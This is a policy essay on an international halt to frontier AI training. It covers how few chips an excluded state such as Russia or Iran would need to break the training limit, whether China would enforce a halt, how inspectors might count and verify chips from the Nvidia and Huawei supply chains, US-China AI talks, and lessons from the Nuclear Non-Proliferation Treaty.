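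### A few thousand chips may be enough

The number of chips a state keeps also matters for a halt, however small the state's share of the world's computing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's training limit of 10²⁴ operations, 1,000 would take 12 days, and 10,000 would take little more than a day. These times assume efficient use, but a state using 10,000 chips at a tenth of that efficiency would still need less than two weeks.

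One percent of Huawei's 2026 target is 7,500 chips, which together perform like about 3,750 H100s. If they were connected in one place and used efficiently, they could exceed the limit in about three days. The excluded states therefore don't need a very productive partnership to threaten a halt, since a single Chinese delivery too small to matter much to ByteDance would be enough.

Breaking the limit wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which leaves a margin for better methods. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. Belfield put the frontier at 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and the same 7,500 Huawei chips would need about ten months to perform that many.

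Belfield expects denying chips to work because chips are hard to stockpile. New generations soon make old ones uncompetitive, so companies have to keep buying. World AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. At that rate, a state that received no new chips would lose more than two-thirds of its share in a year.

This argument is weaker under a halt. Members would stop improving their chips and might limit how many they made, so an outsider's old chips would keep their relative value for longer. Denying a state chips is an effective way to make it fall behind in a race, but it would do little to stop a patient government with 10,000 chips from continuing its research while everyone else paused. To prevent that, members would have to persuade the government to accept inspectors, or seize or disable its chips.

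### Would China enforce a halt against its partners?

China would lose little commercially by abandoning its partners. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Capturing the entire Russian market would add about 6 percent to that, and while the shortage that has kept China from equipping its partners lasts, Huawei could sell the same chips in China. China could have more to lose if Huawei had chips to spare and Russian engineers had spent years building on its software.

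Such a bloc might be politically harder to bring into a halt. China wants a friendly Russia on its northern border and doesn't want to help the United States weaken Russia. Beijing might prefer to bring Russia into the halt and then protect it from the strictest rules.

Under the draft, inspecting a suspected secret site requires the consent of both the United States and China, so China could fairly easily block an inspection in Russia, just as the United States could block one in an allied country. The draft also lets a member sabotage a prohibited project or launch a military strike against it without the Council's prior approval, though the Council would review the action afterwards. But an attack on Russia, a nuclear power, would be extremely dangerous. If China joined a halt, the excluded states might be easier to bring in, but they might also be harder to police.

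### Counting chips from two supply chains

Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips exist, where they are and what they are being used for. A few companies could provide much of this information today. Belfield thinks a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Such a registry would cover most of the world's AI computing but wouldn't include the Ascend chips that SMIC makes for Huawei.

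Even the number of American chips in China is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in. If China declared 660,000 and the highest estimate was right, 940,000 would be undeclared. Inspectors could at least start from Nvidia's sales records and subtract the chips they found in other countries, but for Chinese chips they would depend on the records of Huawei and SMIC.

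Analysts compare customs records to find goods rerouted to Russia, and the same method can expose hidden trade in chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. Epoch AI interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. The method fails when both governments want to hide the same shipment, as China and Russia might with a delivery of accelerators.

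For now, the sales records of foreign memory makers could also help inspectors estimate how many chips Huawei might have built. Inspectors will lose this clue once China makes enough memory of its own.

Some of the checking could also be built into the chips. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply, which takes slightly longer if somebody has moved the chip to another continent. Belfield notes that the members could require such features because they make all the latest chips. They couldn't require Huawei to include them unless China agreed, and if it did, each side would want to examine the other's designs for hidden flaws.

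Ansari found that the hardware checks a treaty would need most are also the least developed. They include on-chip meters that count a chip's operations and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model. Such on-chip mechanisms might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. With two supply chains, engineers would have to do much of this work twice. Ansari thinks chips would need to show signs of tampering but wouldn't have to be tamper-proof, and two governments that distrust each other could probably agree on that standard more easily than on a stricter one.

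Other checks work for any make of chip. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100s. Matching their performance would take about 20,000 of Huawei's latest chips, which would probably make a site larger and harder to hide. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, according to research that Ansari reviews, but nobody has tested it systematically against operators trying to disguise their training runs.

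A common supplier helps inspectors if they can see its records. If Russia, Iran and Belarus all bought from Huawei and China had signed, inspectors could account for most of those countries' new chips by checking one more group of factories and one more set of sales records. That would be simpler than tracing hundreds of traders in Hong Kong and Dubai. If China stayed outside the halt, those records would be secret, and inspectors would know less about Russia's chips than if Russia kept buying smuggled Nvidia ones. The draft requires factories to stop making AI chips if inspectors can't track them, but members couldn't peacefully enforce this in a country that hasn't joined.

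### The United States and China talked while controls remained

Exclusion hasn't prevented China from discussing AI risks with the United States. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory the following month.

On 16 October, Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that the two governments had made progress in talks on AI safety and governance and were setting up a mechanism to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China still could not buy the best AI chips, and it published its own draft export controls the same day. Its commerce ministry said one aim of those controls was "ensuring that AI remains under human control".

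These talks are a long way from a halt, because a government can report an accident without giving up a training run or letting a foreigner into a data centre. Scher and colleagues describe six stages of cooperation, with secure channels between senior AI officials in the second and the halt in the fourth. The notification mechanism would fit near the start of the second stage.

It is also unclear whether the controls helped or hindered the talks. Belfield named China's objections to the controls as one of three obstacles to China joining an international AI agency, along with general hostility and fear of Chinese espionage. But the controls also give the United States something to trade. The talks show only that limited agreements are possible while the controls are in place. China accepting inspectors under those conditions would be better evidence, but it would probably ask the United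 States to relax the controls first.

China apparently negotiated these arrangements for itself, and Russia and Iran are not part of the notification mechanism. If the excluded states held a common position on AI, China would probably have consulted them, and it may have done so privately. But its willingness to deal directly with Washington suggests that its partners would have little say over whether it joined a halt.

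### How might Russia and Iran respond?

Russia's public record suggests it would resist a halt. In November 2023 President Putin called a Western monopoly on AI unacceptable and dangerous. That same month Russia and Belarus voted in a UN committee against a resolution on autonomous weapons that 164 states supported, while China, Iran and North Korea abstained. The resolution mainly asked the UN to collect governments' views, so Russia opposed a very mild step. The resolution didn't cover limits on AI training, which Russia might see differently because they would also bind American companies that are far ahead of its own.

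Russia and Iran joined other BRICS members in a statement on AI that defended national control over regulation. Giving foreign inspectors power over domestic training runs would also be difficult to reconcile with that position.

Iran has a more specific reason for distrust. It had been a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Scher and colleagues cite those attacks as a precedent for using force against a forbidden AI project. An Iranian official could conclude that accepting inspections doesn't protect a country from attack, or that staying outside an agreement would be even more dangerous. If Iran took the first view, cheaper chips might not persuade it to join a halt.

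### What the nuclear treaty suggests

The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to the idea that dependent states follow their hub. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty, and all six of its remaining Warsaw Pact allies had ratified it by the time it came into force in March 1970. China, which had broken with Moscow, did not join until 1992. Before then, it reportedly gave Pakistan, another non-member, a design for a nuclear weapon.

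Soviet allies joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly for their own reasons. Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands, which the treaty did. Cuba relied heavily on Soviet aid but still refused to join until 2002. The Soviet Union also had troops in several of the countries that followed it. China has no troops in Russia, and Russia has its own nuclear weapons and a UN veto, so it is much better placed to refuse China than Bulgaria was to refuse the Soviet Union.
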